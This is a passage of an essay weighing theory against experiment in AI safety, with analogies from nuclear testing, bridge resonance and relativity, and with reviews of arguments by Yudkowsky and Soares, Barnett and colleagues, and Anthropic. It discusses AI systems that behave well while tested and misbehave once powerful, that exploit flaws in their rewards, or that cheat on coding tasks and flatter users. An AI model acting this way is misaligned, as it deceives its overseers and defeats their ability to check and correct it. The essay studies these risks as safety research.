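Their successors were less fortunate. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. They were counting on the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed that the heavier one would contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split the heavier form:

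⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This produced extra tritium and returned a neutron that could cause further reactions. Fallout sickened people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The error was structural, because the calculation had no adequate term for the reaction, and the gap wasn't apparent from the rest of the physics. The country's first full-scale hydrogen device, in 1952, used liquid hydrogen as its main fuel, so its success provided little evidence about lithium. Physicists could have found the reaction by firing fast enough neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory. The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports a modest version of Altair's hope. Theorists can get a dangerous device right the first time if they have measured the parts, but they can still be badly wrong about a part they didn't think worth measuring.

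His other example is cosmology. Nobody can experiment on the origin of the universe, but cosmologists have rejected theories because of what they saw in the sky. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* discusses the Wright brothers, whose work was closer to engineering. They began by trusting the published figures on wings, then collected their own when they realised that many of those figures were wrong.

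### A proof about a bridge

In an older exchange on LessWrong, two AI safety researchers argued about whether proofs can make a system safe in a complicated environment. The sceptic imagined engineers who assume that the force on a bridge will never exceed some value K and prove that the bridge can't collapse under such a force. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large movement.

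The other researcher replied that engineers don't need to think of resonance in advance, because it follows from the equations of motion. For a simple model of a bridge, the equations give

sway = (sway under a steady push) / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the rhythm of the push divided by the bridge's natural rhythm, and ζ is the damping, which measures how quickly the bridge stops swaying by itself. With ζ at 0.01, a slow push with r = 0.1 causes about 1% more sway than a steady one. At r = 1, the sway is 50 times as large. A force of one-fiftieth of K can then move the bridge as far as a steady force of K.

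So each researcher is right about a different model. If the engineers' model contains only steady forces, their proof is valid but doesn't cover resonance. If the model contains the equations of motion, the proof covers resonance even if nobody has heard of it. Theory is attractive for safety mainly because a good model can reveal dangers that its makers never listed.

But even the better model can leave something out. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed so much that it closed after two days. Its engineers understood resonance but had not allowed for how people walk on a moving floor. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the sway, so they pushed in time with it and made it worse. The engineers learned this only when crowds walked on the bridge, and then fixed the sway with dampers.

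The defender of proofs also argued that theory matters more when the stakes are high and the task is new. Engineers can test the parts of a Mars spacecraft on Earth, but they need a theory to know what those tests imply about Mars. The sceptic agreed that people have to extrapolate but denied that they need theorems to do so, since programmers constantly write new kinds of code without proving anything about it.

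The sceptic also compared a rough method with a perfect one that may not be ready in time. Suppose someone will toss a coin 21 times and you must say whether there were more heads than tails. One machine reports each toss with a 1% chance of error. Another never makes a mistake, but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The rough machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for the perfect one if you guess whenever it isn't ready.

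This is a good argument for not relying entirely on proofs. However, the rough machine does well because its errors are independent. If an AI system recognises when it is being tested, all the reports can be wrong together, and adding more reports won't help.

### Getting it right the first time

Experiments can't be the whole answer if there would be no recovering from the first serious mistake. The essay *AGI Ruin* argues that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* explains why earlier tests may not help. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse the powers of a dictator. It could make him the pretend dictator of a town and watch him. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

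The post argues that only a theory of how Bob's mind works could connect the two situations. It then warns that theories often fail in new conditions as well. Newton's mechanics had passed an enormous number of tests by 1900. According to Einstein, the momentum of an object moving at speed v is larger than Newton's formula gives by a factor of

1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a satellite moving at 8 kilometres a second, the correction is less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light it is 15%, and at nine-tenths of it Newton's figure is too low by a factor of 2.3. Before Einstein, almost the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury.

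The first-try argument therefore counts against untested theory at least as much as it counts against experiments on weak systems. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* does not recommend working without data. It calls for a science of minds in which rival teams understand existing AI systems well enough to write small programs by hand that do what only trained networks can do now, and to predict strange failures before anyone sees them. Predicting failures is an out-of-sample test that researchers could run on today's models. The post says that nobody is close to such a science, and it mainly advises humanity to stop building more powerful AI and look for another route to a good future.

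Others reject the premise that developers get only one try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, as most technologies do. They give Microsoft as an example of something with intermediate power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. At such stages, developers could notice problems and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

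Gradual progress would help, but it doesn't fully answer the example of Bob. He could pass through village, town and county without misbehaving if he could see at each stage that he would lose. Whether the intermediate failures resemble the final one is an empirical question that people can only partly answer beforehand. Some researchers conclude that if there is only one try, the most urgent task is to arrange for more, for example by slowing down at each stage for long enough to learn from it.

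Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the general case for experiments, which is that there are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone". The company warns that theorists can easily spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It still sees a place for theory, and says that good experiments often make better theory possible.

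Anthropic adds that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. This argument is convenient for a company that builds and sells such models, though that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic also concedes the theorists' main point, that if safe AI is practically impossible, the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist.

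### Predictions nobody can check yet

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, aim their criticism mainly at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange drives that nobody intended, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems and is therefore unfalsifiable in practice.

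Barnett and colleagues object in particular to how the book treats evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour, such as chatbots cheating on programming tasks or flattering their users, as a sign of alien drives. But they dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers trained the chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office.

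The rule for updating odds limits this objection. Suppose a system with alien drives misbehaves in 10% of tests and one without them misbehaves in 5%. A single bad result doubles the odds of alien drives. A single good result multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, which lowers them by about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one without contradiction, but they must give good results some weight. In this example, about 13 independent good results cancel out one bad one.

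If a system with alien drives would behave well on purpose until it was powerful, it would behave like a system without them in every test before then, so behaviour would not be evidence either way. This makes the theory, like a climate prediction, very hard to test, but it doesn't make it false. The critics' view has a similar problem, because nobody can check in advance that the methods which made GPT-5 more obedient than GPT-1 will also work on a system that could overpower its developers.

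In the discussion of the essay, several readers defended logical arguments for cases where the relevant behaviour can't appear until AI systems are very capable. One noted that the word "alien" hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. These readers answered the demand for direct evidence fairly, but they didn't explain how anyone could discover an error in a long logical argument. The critics are right that supporters of such an argument should look for predictions that can be tested earlier and on which the two sides disagree.

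### What theory can offer without new data

One theorist, writing on LessWrong, took a middle position after looking at AI safety projects close to fields they knew well. The theorist thought some were thin excuses to fund researchers' existing hobbies and others were meaningless strings of scientific words, but that people who worry about such work sometimes reject even mild and clearly useful new ideas as too theoretical. Good theorists also fall into what the theorist called "elegance traps", in which an early success leads them to extend a programme long after it has stopped producing anything new.

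The post names Dan Shechtman among scientists who followed their sense of elegance before others accepted their ideas, but he is a better example of the value of observation. A theorem rules out fivefold symmetry in crystals with a regularly repeating pattern. In 1982 Shechtman saw a pattern with that kind of symmetry when he examined an aluminium alloy with an electron microscope. The theorem was correct, but it didn't apply to the alloy, because the alloy's atoms were in an orderly arrangement that never repeats.

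*How theory can help AI safety*, by researchers in agent foundations, makes fairly modest claims. The researchers hope to show that some things are possible, that others are impractical, or that a whole class of systems tends to behave in a certain way. They don't expect to produce formulas like Newton's laws, which engineers can put numbers into.

They use Einstein's equation E = mc² as an example of showing that something is possible. One gram of matter corresponds to about 90 trillion joules, roughly the energy of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. This gave physicists a good reason to study radioactivity. But the equation gives the same figure for a gram of uranium and a gram of sand, and only experiments showed which one people could use for energy. Similarly, a mathematical description of a corrigible agent could give engineers a goal without showing them how to train such an agent.

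*How theory can help AI safety* uses chaos and the weather to illustrate how theory can rule something out. In the fish pond, for example, an error doubles every week on average, so counting the fish 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten weeks, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Better counting will therefore never give forecasters a forecast for next year. The essay acknowledges that the argument also needs observations, to establish what kind of system the weather is.

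The essay's third hope is for results like those in computer science that show how quickly the number of steps in a task grows with the size of the input. A programmer with a million records can choose a method that takes n² steps over one that takes n³ without timing either, because the second takes a million times as many. The LessWrong commenter cautioned that a method can count as fast in theory and still be useless if it takes, say, 10¹⁰⁰ × n steps. Constants like that 10¹⁰⁰ are usually small enough in practice for the rule of thumb to work, but programmers know this from using computers.

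Some results of this kind already exist for AI. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers accepted for a conference in January 2026. The first proves that aligning an AI system with all human values is intractable, and that agents with limited resources in large environments will inevitably exploit flaws in their rewards. The second gives guarantees of corrigibility for a narrow class of goals, even when the agent can see only part of its surroundings.

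An impossibility proof can save a lot of wasted effort, and it needs no data if its assumptions are weak enough to cover every realistic system. But knowing that reward exploitation is inevitable isn't enough to predict how often an AI system will exploit its rewards or how much harm it will do. The second paper's guarantee of corrigibility bounds the chance of failure in terms of the agent's errors in learning and planning, so anyone who wants to apply the bound to a real system has to find out how large those errors are.

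Theory has not yet settled whether an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal will eventually destroy almost everything people value. Many researchers fear AI because they expect this outcome. *How theory can help AI safety* says that theorem-level support for this belief is "entirely absent", although its authors think progress is possible. They also hope to find a training method that produces corrigible agents with a probability above zero. That would be a start, but the probability could still be as low as one in a billion.

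### Connecting theory with current models

One participant in the 2025 discussion did offer the critics a prediction. It came from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. Each program of length L, in binary digits, gets a weight of

2^(−L)

so a program of 10 digits counts about 1,000 times as much as one of 20. The method predicts the next item in a sequence by a weighted vote among all the programs that reproduce the sequence so far. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of perfect learning.

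The participant had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from this kind of distribution without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. The same comment mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, in which a model predicted ordinary text better after first being trained on a similar artificial task. The participant had not yet looked into that result and called the whole connection "very loose".

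This is still the right kind of evidence, because the prediction came before the test and concerned systems that anyone can examine. It is weak because "reasonably good" is an easy standard to meet. Any flexible learner should do fairly well on sequences from short programs, since many of those sequences simply repeat. A stronger test would look for sequences on which the theory's predictions differ from those of a simple baseline.

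The original commenter described a less successful attempt by John Wentworth, who works on a theory of natural abstractions. Wentworth tried to close the gap between theory and practice quickly by creating a product, which the commenter said failed. This is a critic's account, and products fail for many reasons. Still, Wentworth had set himself a task he could fail at, which most theories of agents don't allow.

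### If proofs become cheap

Theorists would work much faster if AI systems could prove theorems in bulk, though how much this would help depends on what is holding them back. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one researcher said he had a good idea of the theorems he wanted and mainly lacked the mathematical skill to prove them. An AI system that supplied proofs would remove his main obstacle. Another participant thought nobody yet knew which theorems to prove, and that finding the right statement was probably harder than proving it.

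A simple example supports the second view. Many theorems about training treat it as a smooth slide downhill towards lower error. Suppose the error is x²/2, where x is a parameter. A smooth slide always takes x to zero, and a computer could check the proof. Real training moves in steps, and each step changes x to

(1 − η)x

where η is the step size. If η is 0.1, x shrinks towards zero, as the theorem says. If η is 2.5, x goes from 1 to −1.5, then to 2.25 and then to −3.4, so the error grows without limit. The proof has no mistake in it, and checking it a thousand times would never reveal that it describes a different process.

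A proof may not be the most important thing to have. One participant said he would be comfortable switching on an AI system that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to four quintillion. The doubtful part of such an argument would be the link between the conjecture and the system's safety, which is a claim about the world.

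If proofs took little effort to produce, there would also be many more theories to choose from. By the formula for the bus inspector's checks, a much longer list of candidates needs only slightly more testing. Many new theories would therefore be welcome if theorists can make even a few hundred independent checks under the right conditions. No such checks can be made today for theories that concern only superintelligent systems.
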